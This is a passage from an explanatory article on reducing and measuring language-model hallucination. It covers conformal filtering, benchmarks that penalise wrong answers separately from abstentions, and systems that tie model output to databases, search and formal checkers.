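A further change made the guarantee hold for groups of questions as well as on average. In tests on biographies, the system kept more claims about people whose Wikipedia pages had many views and fewer about obscure people, and its reliability no longer depended on popularity. These tests allowed up to three false claims to remain. When Cherian and colleagues allowed none and still tried to keep most of the text, they could rarely guarantee even a 50% chance of success.

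These later experiments used thousands of answers, so language models, rather than people, marked the claims. The guarantees therefore cover agreement with the models' marks, which can be wrong.

Filtering claims separately can also leave text that no longer makes sense, as with the unexplained closure of Anna Berg's magazine. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method so that the claims it keeps are coherent as well as factual.

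### When the calibration data no longer match

The guarantee can fail if new answers differ from the calibration answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this with models given a relevant reference text. They set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers fell below the target in several cases, especially at strict targets and on maths problems. Some scoring methods still met the target, but only by removing many more true claims, and they did not meet it consistently with other models.

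In a second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply as they replaced more claims. The test was severe because they kept only false claims that a language model rated as something it might have written. Adding similar falsehoods to the calibration answers restored the guarantee if there were at least as many as in the test. But this raised the cut-off so far that many more answers ended up empty. A developer would also have to know in advance how common such errors will be.

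Empty answers can hide these problems, because they count as error-free. Chen and colleagues recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, and how many of those are free of errors. They found that larger models did not reliably give better claim scores. A small program that checks whether the reference text supports a claim did as well as language models or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But it needs a suitable reference text, so it does not help when a model answers from memory.

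The guarantee can fail when a model's settings change, even if the kind of question stays the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested this with eight small models and four sets of questions, changing either the temperature or the *quantization*, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Either change can alter the scores, and tests that used the same settings for calibration and evaluation substantially overstated how reliable the models would be in practice. A developer can recalibrate after changing these settings, but customers of a closed model may not know when the provider has changed them.

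## Benchmarks that count wrong answers separately from abstentions

Filtering out doubtful claims and training a model to abstain both leave more questions unanswered, which most benchmarks penalise. They report *accuracy*, the share of all questions a model gets right, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A few benchmarks count abstentions and wrong answers separately, so readers can see how often models guess.

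### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy, like the usual right-or-wrong reward in training, favours even a wild guess over an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any grader that awards only 1 or 0 and gives 0 for abstaining. One of the possible answers must be right, so whatever the model believes, at least one has some chance of scoring.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential evaluations from four leaderboards. Only WildBench, which grades replies to real users' messages, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may favour guessing, because on its ten-point scale a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

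Two OpenAI models show how misleading accuracy can be. Kalai and colleagues gave both of them SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without extra instructions and then with a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
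| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy without the instruction, although it answered more than three-quarters of the questions incorrectly. GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead when the instruction is given, so its lower accuracy without it came from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

With the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered an extra 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. It had therefore tended to abstain on questions it was less likely to get right, though more than half of the answers it did give were wrong.

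### How a penalty sets the threshold

When a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, the confidence threshold for answering is t = L/(1 + L). Ordinary accuracy has L = 0, so any guess is worthwhile, while a penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%.

A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns these into 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which equals −L. With t = 0.75, the scores become 1, 0 and −3. Kalai and colleagues prefer the partial-credit version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

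Penalising errors to encourage abstention is an old idea, which Kalai and colleagues trace to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. The penalty is hard to choose because some errors do more harm than others. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, while overstating how much weight a lift can carry could kill someone. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without quantifying the differences. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report published with the model, uses a "net score" with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold arguably better than the usual 0%, but not right for every use.

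They therefore propose *open rubrics*, in which each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. The model can then guess when the rules reward guessing and abstain when they penalize errors heavily. They want existing benchmarks to adopt open rubrics, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if most of the scores developers compete on still reward guessing.

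### Stating the penalty in the question

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and each model's default settings. They ran each model alone and with a simple hallucination check, in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

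They first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring, then added the scoring rule to each question. Each cell in this table gives the average score without the check, followed by the score with it:

| Model | L = 0, unstated | L = 1, unstated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
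| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

All 16 differences were statistically significant. The check lowers scores only in the first column, which is ordinary accuracy. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of questions each model answered wrongly. The check reduced this share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the four models.

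The gains of one or two points in the third column come instead from having a second attempt. When the question said that abstaining earned nothing, the system picked the better of the two answers rather than abstaining. The comparison still supports open rubrics, because a system needs to know the scoring rule to decide whether to pick an answer or abstain.

Stating a penalty of 1 also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. So the models adjusted to the stated penalty, but not enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

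A score is below zero exactly when the share of given answers that are right is below the threshold. At a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and fewer than 75% of the models' answers were right. At a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%, and fewer than 90% were right. A calibrated model that followed the rule would have exceeded these percentages, because it would have answered only when its chance of being right was above the threshold.

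The check improved the scores at these higher penalties too, but it has limits, which the results with the scoring unstated roughly show. Gemini 3 Pro with the check gave 61 right and 9 wrong answers per 100 questions, so 87% of its answers were right. That is enough for a positive score with a penalty of 3, but not with a penalty of 9. Like semantic entropy, the check also misses errors that the model repeats. It missed about two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's errors, perhaps because the model already abstained on a third of the questions and tended to repeat its remaining errors. The check also takes three requests instead of one.

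Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use. Such a test could also measure whether a model can infer that a mistake would be serious, such as one about how many people a lift can hold. A model that follows stated penalties perfectly might still guess when a user asks about the lift without stating one.

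### How AA-Omniscience scores models

The most extensive public record of wrong answers and abstentions comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of factual knowledge. GPT-5 wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated process removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The models answer without search or other tools. They are told that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

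One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton. The right answer is 24.8. A grading model marks "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as wrong and "I'm not certain" as not attempted. It then calculates two main figures, apart from accuracy:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (all questions − right)

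The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

This rate is a share of the questions a model did not get right, not of all the answers it gave. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, so it answered 37% of all questions wrongly. Dividing this by the 43% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of 86%. Of its answers that were either right or wrong, only 39% were wrong. A model with an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 10% would answer 5% of the questions wrongly and have a net score of 45, more than twice GPT-5.5's, despite its lower accuracy.

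The hallucination rate can also go up when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50% of the questions right and 10% wrong, and abstains on the rest. Its rate is 20%, because it answered wrongly on 10 of the 50 percent it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to half of the questions it abstained on, it gets 70% right and still 10% wrong, but its rate rises to 33% because the 10% is now divided by 30%. Its net score improves from 40 to 60.

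Conversely, a model that knows very little can have an excellent rate. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported in August and September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, with about a billion parameters. It answered at most 1% of the questions wrongly, so it must have abstained on nearly everything it could not answer.

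Such a program would also have a net score of 0, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. No real model came close to abstaining on every question, since even the most cautious attempted 42% of them. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers, which would lower the break-even probability to one in three.

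Some answers are recorded as errors because they are not precise enough. For example, one question in the grader's instructions asks when a feature first appeared in NumPy, a software library. The right answer is version 1.5.0, and "1.5" is counted as wrong. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the questions are all in English and that GPT-5 helped write them, which might favour related models.

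### Results from November 2025 to November 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had net scores above zero when the test began. The highest score was 4.8. By April 2026 the highest was 33, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and by August it was 43, from Claude Fable 5. In September, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first, with 44.

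These scores all come from the original questions. Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The table below shows some of these results in more detail. Where Artificial Analysis reports only two of the figures, the others are calculated from the formulas and may be off by a few points because of rounding.

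| Date | Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 63% | 43 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| November 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
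| November 2026 (v1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Models have improved their scores either by answering more questions correctly or by giving fewer wrong answers. The Claude Fable models did the first, but they still usually guess when they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Fable 5's record score in June to high accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. (The result isn't purely Fable's, because the system passed 9% of the questions to Claude Opus 4.8.) Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1, but it gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers.

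Google had made a similar change earlier in the year. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54%, a hallucination rate of 88% and a net score of 13, according to VentureBeat. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a hallucination rate 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. A rate of 50% and a net score of 33 imply an accuracy of about 55%. The new model therefore answered hardly any more questions correctly, and nearly all of its 20-point gain came from abstaining more often instead of giving wrong answers.

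The choice of penalty affects which model looks best. These are the scores that Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon would get for the same answers in version 1.1 under different penalties:

| Penalty | Threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 is ahead on accuracy, but Carbon is far ahead if wrong answers carry a heavy penalty. Of Carbon's answers that were graded right or wrong, about 93% were right, so it passes even the 90% threshold that all four models failed in the *Nature* experiment. However, the two tests use different questions, and Fable might abstain more often if the prompt stated such a penalty.

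Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate in version 1.1, at 4%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) wrongly credits Carbon with the lowest rate. Argon was not among the top three for net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis also includes abstention in a general ranking of models, which goes some way towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the overall index, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate.

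### Questions that have no answer

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain only questions with a known answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which no one could answer properly as written. Some had unknown answers, some rested on false premises and others left out necessary information. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones.

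Reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in maths and science, where developers train reasoning models most heavily. A likely cause is that the usual right-or-wrong reward gives a model nothing for noticing that a problem lacks the information needed. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention, but Kirichenko and colleagues did not think it fixed the models' poor reasoning about uncertainty.

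The SimpleQA results suggest that reasoning models don't have to be poor at abstaining. Both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are reasoning models, but without special instructions, o4-mini abstained on 3% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 63%. These results are weaker evidence about questions that have no answer, because a model can learn to abstain on obscure facts and still fail to notice a false premise.

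### What abstentions reveal about a model's threshold

A model that answers some questions and declines others behaves as if it had a threshold, but its overall results don't show where that threshold is. Suppose a model answers 60 questions on which it has a 95% chance of being right and 30 on which it has a 55% chance. About 82% of its answers will be right, which looks cautious, but its threshold is no higher than 55%.

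When Kalai and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to guess if unsure, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. It had previously abstained on about 33% of the questions, so if it now answered them all, it got about 27% of them right, compared with 55% of those it had answered before. The questions it had declined were therefore, on average, too risky to answer under a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer.

A low net score can mean that a model's confidence threshold is too low or that its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right. Stating the penalty for wrong answers may fix the first problem but can't fix the second. Testing the same model with several stated penalties can help distinguish the two. Each penalty gives one point on the risk-coverage curve, and if a higher penalty makes the model abstain more without making its remaining answers more accurate, the model's confidence ranks its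 answers poorly.

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, as used here, don't include confidence scores, so we can't calculate an AUROC or a calibration error from their results. The results also cover only short answers, so they don't show which claims in a longer text are doubtful. A user who needs 95% accuracy can choose a model with few recorded errors, but still has no score for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

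Models report their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, but Kalai and colleagues warn against treating the resulting calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error, even though it gives users false answers.

AA-Omniscience has the opposite limitation, because it discards some of the uncertainty that models express. In one example from its grading instructions, a model asked who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply counts as not attempted, just as a bare "I don't know" would.

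## Systems that connect a language model to a store of facts

Two systems that predate the chatbot era attached a usable confidence to individual facts. IBM's Watson, which played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, answered only when its confidence was high enough. Google's Knowledge Vault held 1.6 billion candidate facts, each with a probability of being true.

### Watson and Knowledge Vault

A *Jeopardy!* contestant who answers a clue correctly gains its dollar value, and one who answers wrongly loses the same amount. Tactics aside, this is a penalty of 1 per error, so a contestant should answer only when more than 50% sure. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, describe how IBM's program worked out its confidence in a few seconds:

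1. It searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles, databases and other sources for several hundred candidate answers.
2. It dropped the least promising and scored about 100 of the rest in more than 50 ways. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes, and a check on dates ruled out Thoreau, born in 1817.
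3. It merged the scores of equivalent answers, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe".
4. A classifier trained on questions with known answers turned the scores into a probability that the best candidate was right.

When the threshold was set so that Watson answered 70% of the clues, about 85% of its answers were right. When it had to answer every clue, a little over 67% were right, so it must have been right on well under half of the clues it would have declined. Its project leader, Ferrucci (2013), recalls that it defeated two human champions in January 2011.

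Ferrucci and colleagues estimate that Watson could have answered fewer than 2% of the clues with a database query alone, because the clues involved so many kinds of relation. They also tested two simpler systems, one that used only text search and one that used only a database. The text-search system found more of the answers, but its scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The database system's confidence was more informative, but its accuracy dropped quickly when it had to answer more of the clues.

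Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014) tried to make the database much larger in *Knowledge Vault*, which stored each fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). Some programs extracted triples from web pages, and others estimated how plausible each triple was given the contents of Freebase, a large public database. A classifier combined these signals, and a final step rescaled its output into probabilities. About 271 million triples had a probability of at least 0.9, and a third of those were not yet in Freebase.

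The example of the hockey player Barry Richter shows how the signals combined. Two web pages contained weak evidence that he had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which gave the triple a probability of 0.14. Freebase listed Madison as his home town, which raised the probability to 0.61. The conclusion was right, but the same reasoning would also raise the probability of the local university for a Madison native who had studied elsewhere.

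Dong and colleagues report that about 90% of the triples given a probability of 0.9 were true, judged against Freebase. They counted a triple as true if Freebase contained it and false if Freebase listed only other objects for the same subject and relation. They excluded triples for which Freebase listed no object. Since 71% of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth, the test left out many of the facts for which a new source would be most useful. The AUROC was 0.869 on a sample checked by hand, compared with 0.959 with the Freebase labels.

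Both systems had advantages that a chatbot lacks. Each dealt with one narrow kind of question, either "Does this candidate fit this clue?" or "Does this relation hold between these two things?" The answers were short, and the developers had thousands of cases with known answers for training a classifier. The scores were also based on outside evidence, such as the number of websites that gave a fact, rather than on how probable a sentence sounded. Even so, Watson needed new training examples for a different question set, on which its accuracy rose from 51% to 67% after the adjustment.

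A chatbot, by contrast, takes any question and replies in prose. Developers have found five main ways to connect that prose to something that can be checked. Fang and Mackenzie's question, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, is a good test of each because it requires two facts and a comparison. The chatbot in their example gave the right densities (1.33 for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn) but compared them incorrectly.

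### Retrieving documents and writing from them

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program splits a collection of documents into passages and represents each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and puts them in the model's prompt. For the Jupiter question, the program might retrieve two encyclopedia entries, and the model should copy the densities from them before comparing them.

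The first step that can go wrong is the search. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* points out that when several items lie close together in this numerical space, the search is not guaranteed to return the right one. It might, for example, mistakenly return a passage about the density of Jupiter's atmosphere.

The model can also ignore a correct passage. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) tested this by replacing the facts about 400 people, places and other subjects with those of another subject of the same type, so that Paris might receive London's population and area. They put the altered records in the prompt of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and asked 1,072 questions. The model gave the altered answer 87.3% of the time overall, 77.8% for the most popular quarter of subjects and 89.1% for the least popular quarter. Some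 of its other answers were the original facts, and some matched neither version. The exact rates depend on the wording of the prompt, but the pattern suggests that a retrieved correction works least well where the model has learned the old fact best.

Retrieval gives the reader a source to open, and it gives each passage a similarity score. The score measures only how closely the passage matches the question, so a page with the wrong density for Jupiter would score as well as a page with the right one. A threshold on similarity can therefore show that the collection has nothing on a subject, but measuring confidence in the answer requires another method, such as repeated sampling or a probe.

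### Turning the question into a database query

A language model can instead translate the question into a query. For Jupiter and Saturn, the query would look up both densities in a table of planets and compare them. Wikidata's query service and Wolfram's computational tools can run queries written by a model.

Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) built DataGemma at Google and describe it in *Knowing When to Ask*. It connects a language model to Data Commons, a collection of more than 250 billion data points from census bureaus, the United Nations and other public bodies. In one version, the model writes a statistic from memory and adds a plain-English question describing it. A second program picks out the place, the quantity and the type of comparison in that question, matches them to a fixed template and retrieves a number. The user sees the retrieved number beside the model's own.

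Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this on 101 requests, most of them about public statistics. When Data Commons returned a number, it was right about 58% of the time, while the models' own numbers were right 5% of the time for the smaller model and 17% for the larger. This is a large improvement, but a user who trusted every number from Data Commons would still often have been misled. In 21–27% of cases, Data Commons returned the wrong figure, often because it lacked the right one and supplied a related one, where a strict fact engine would have returned nothing. In another 7%, the model had generated a poor query.

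Many questions got no number, most often because Data Commons did not hold the data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that 23–24% got a response, although the counts in their tables imply a somewhat higher figure.

In the other version of DataGemma, the model first writes several questions, and the system retrieves whole tables for Gemini 1.5 Pro to write from. Gemini copied numbers from the tables with 99% accuracy, but only 72–76% of the conclusions it drew from them were right. Between 6% and 20% were wrong, and the rest went beyond the data. For example, it inferred from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals and families. The chatbot in the Jupiter example made this kind of error.

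A database query gives a clearer signal for abstention than a document search, because the requested record either exists or does not. This signal is useful only if the query correctly represents the question. A record could also carry a probability, as in Knowledge Vault, but the system would then need a separate estimate of how likely it was to have translated the question into the correct query. A developer could measure that by testing the system on questions whose correct queries are known.

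### Writing first and checking afterwards

In a third design, the model answers from memory, and another program splits the answer into claims and looks for evidence about each one. Fang and Mackenzie's program writes two search queries per claim, sends them to five search engines and has a language model read the results. In the Jupiter example, it marked "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn" as not factual.

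Fang and Mackenzie tested the program on 50 answers from an existing benchmark. With GPT-5.2 as the checker, 97% of the claims it labelled factual were true. But only 75% of the answers in which it approved every claim were free of errors, because one missed error makes the whole answer wrong. They attribute this lower figure to a cautious rule that marks claims as not factual when sources conflict. This explanation is not convincing, because such caution should make the program reject good answers rather than approve bad ones.

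Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval*, describe a checker from the Technical University of Munich that tries structured records before the web. It works on one claim at a time:

1. Identify the people, places and things in the claim, and retrieve every triple about them from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia.
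2. Keep the five triples most relevant to the claim.
3. Ask a language model whether they support the claim, refute it or do not settle it.
4. If they do not settle it, rewrite the claim as three to five web searches, keep the five best snippets and ask again.

Kolli and colleagues tested it on 1,000 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, using GPT-4o mini as the language model. In this table, precision is roughly the share of verdicts that were right, recall is the share of claims that got the right verdict, and F1 combines the two:

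| Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model's memory) | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
| Database only | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| Web only | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| Database, then web | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.917 |

A newer model, GPT-4.1 mini, raised the full system's F1 to 0.931. The database gave the most reliable verdicts but missed a quarter of the claims, much like the database version of Watson. Searching the database before the web raised F1 by less than 0.01 over searching the web alone, and a test of 1,000 claims is too small to confirm a difference of that size. The stronger reason to include the database is that a reader can check a triple quickly.

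These figures leave out the claims that FEVER labels "not enough information". With those included, accuracy fell to 0.702. Kolli and colleagues argue that many of these labels are wrong, because the web often contains the evidence. They took 150 such claims for which their system had found evidence, and in over 70% of them at least one of two human annotators judged it sufficient. They acknowledge that the system has no proper way to indicate missing evidence, so it lacks the most important property of a fact engine.

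Checking text after it is written works with any model, including a closed one, because the checker needs only the text. Both of these systems give a verdict rather than a probability, but in one version of the Munich system a small classifier computes a probability for each of the three verdicts. Those probabilities could be calibrated against labelled claims. The program can introduce new errors when it splits the text, chooses its searches or reads the results. It may also miss an error if it would make the same one itself and finds only weak evidence against it.

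### Keeping facts out of the model's weights

In the designs above, the model's own memory may still conflict with the records. Another approach is to train the model so that it has less to remember. This idea comes partly from kNN-LM, a 2019 method that searches the training text for passages similar to what the model has just written and raises the probability of the words that followed them. *Facts as Experts* (2020) proposed a separate memory of facts that people could edit. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, point out that kNN-LM consults its store constantly and treats all knowledge alike. They wanted a model that looks up specific facts but learns general knowledge, such as that everyone has a mother, through ordinary training.

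They had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, and used the results to train a smaller model that marked facts throughout Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million triples and a copy of the text with a lookup before each fact, such as (Napoleon, birth date). They then pretrained new models on this copy, but left the looked-up values out of the training loss:

loss = −Σ mₜ × log P(token t | earlier tokens)

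Here mₜ is 0 for tokens that came from the database and 1 for all others. Training doesn't reward the model for predicting "1769", so it does little to make the model memorise Napoleon's birth year, but it does reward the model for producing the right lookup at the right point. When the finished model writes "Jupiter has a density of", it should produce the lookup (Jupiter, density), receive 1.33 from the database, and continue from there.

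Zhao and colleagues compared models with the same size and training text. The *FActScore* figures are for biographies and include a penalty for short texts, and the other test asks for one missing word in a statement:

| Model | *FActScore* | Missing word found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 382 million parameters | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| With lookups, same size | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| With lookups, database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
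| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0% | 60.5% |

The lookups more than doubled the small model's factual precision and brought it close to a model 18 times larger. But about two-thirds of its claims were still unsupported. A model can write a claim without looking anything up, and the database contains mistakes from the automatic marking. In another comparison, retrieving four whole Wikipedia articles worked better than lookups for finding missing words (75.8% against 58.7%) but worse for biographies (20.1% against 23.9%).

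The separate database made it much easier to delete facts. Zhao and colleagues used a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each, and tried to remove 5% of the material by deleting the corresponding database entries, with no further training. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never been given the deleted facts, and performance on everything else was unchanged. The best competing method had to retrain the model and made it somewhat worse at other tasks. Deletion is less certain for facts about real people, because some still end up in the model's weights. With its database off, the model in the table still completed 38.5% of the statements, though it could have guessed some from context.

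Queries rarely match an entry word for word, so the system finds the most similar entry and applies a threshold, rejecting the entry if the similarity is below 0.6. As with document search, this tests whether the entry fits the query, not whether the entry is true.

Crespin and colleagues showed that an existing model can learn similar behaviour without new pretraining. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to pause and query YAGO, a public database with 109 million facts, using a special token for each of 99 relations. On a set of questions about obscure subjects, models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were 79–81% accurate, compared with 16–27% without the fine-tuning or the database. The test used exact Wikipedia titles in place of ambiguous names, which made lookups easier than in ordinary use. With the altered facts described earlier, the fine-tuned model gave the database's answer 96.1% of the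 time, and it did almost as well on famous subjects as on obscure ones.

Most of the system's remaining errors came from choosing the wrong relation or the wrong person or thing. When a query finds no record, the system inserts a failure marker, and the model completes the sentence from memory. Crespin and colleagues trained the model to do this by deliberately making 10% of the lookups fail. For a fact engine, a developer would have to train the system to drop the sentence instead. The marker makes this possible by showing exactly which facts have no record.

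### Passing the output to a formal checker

A formal checker accepts a conclusion only if it follows from stated premises by fixed rules. Communications of the ACM gives the example of Google's AlphaProof, which was designed for Mathematical Olympiad problems and wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean. Lean's checker examined each attempt, and the model kept trying until a proof passed.

For the planets, another program would first translate the chatbot's answer into something like this:

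- density(Jupiter) = 1.33
- density(Saturn) = 0.69
- "x is less dense than y" means density(x) < density(y)
- Conclusion: Jupiter is less dense than Saturn.

The checker would reject the conclusion because 1.33 is not less than 0.69, and so catch the chatbot's mistake, which a separate search for each density would miss. But if the two densities were swapped in the premises, the checker would accept the false conclusion.

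A successful check makes it practically certain that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it provides no evidence that the premises are true or that the chatbot's text was translated correctly. Suppose the premises are two densities, each with a 98% chance of being right, the translation has a 95% chance of being right, and the three are independent. Even when the check succeeds, the confidence in the whole argument is only about 91% (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.95).

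In mathematics, the premises are agreed axioms and definitions, so formal checking removes most of the uncertainty. Computer programs and plans can also have precise specifications. According to Communications of the ACM, formal checking is a poor fit for chatbots, partly because each application needs its own tools. It could still be a last step after a database query, when the records are already in a form a checker can use.

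### The case for keeping language and knowledge apart

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that language models learn to produce plausible statements, which need not be correct. They propose adding a store of explicit knowledge and rules of thumb, with a program that works out what follows from them. Their example is Cyc, a project that Lenat led for decades. Because such a program records every step of its reasoning and the origin of every fact, people can audit even a long argument. Lenat and Marcus think that a trustworthy general AI will need both approaches.

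Wikidata founder Denny Vrandečić spoke on the same theme in a May 2023 keynote, recorded in Simia's *The Future of Knowledge Graphs in a World of Large Language Models*. According to an unsigned abstract in the Knowledge Graph Conference's *Keynote Session*, apparently for the same talk, structured databases will always be brittle and language models will always hallucinate, so each should do what the other does badly.

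The experiments support part of this case. Editing one record immediately changed the answers of Crespin and colleagues' model, while models that kept their facts in the weights needed hundreds of training steps to learn the same changes. Separate storage also lets a small model use a large body of facts.

But the separation is incomplete, because a model needs some information about a subject to generate a good query about it. Crespin and colleagues give the example of 9-hydroxyrisperidone. A model with no information about what kind of thing this is has no basis for querying its side effects rather than its population. Their system therefore supplies a short description of each subject. Without these descriptions, accuracy on the obscure questions fell by 13 to 23 percentage points.

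### Objections and replies

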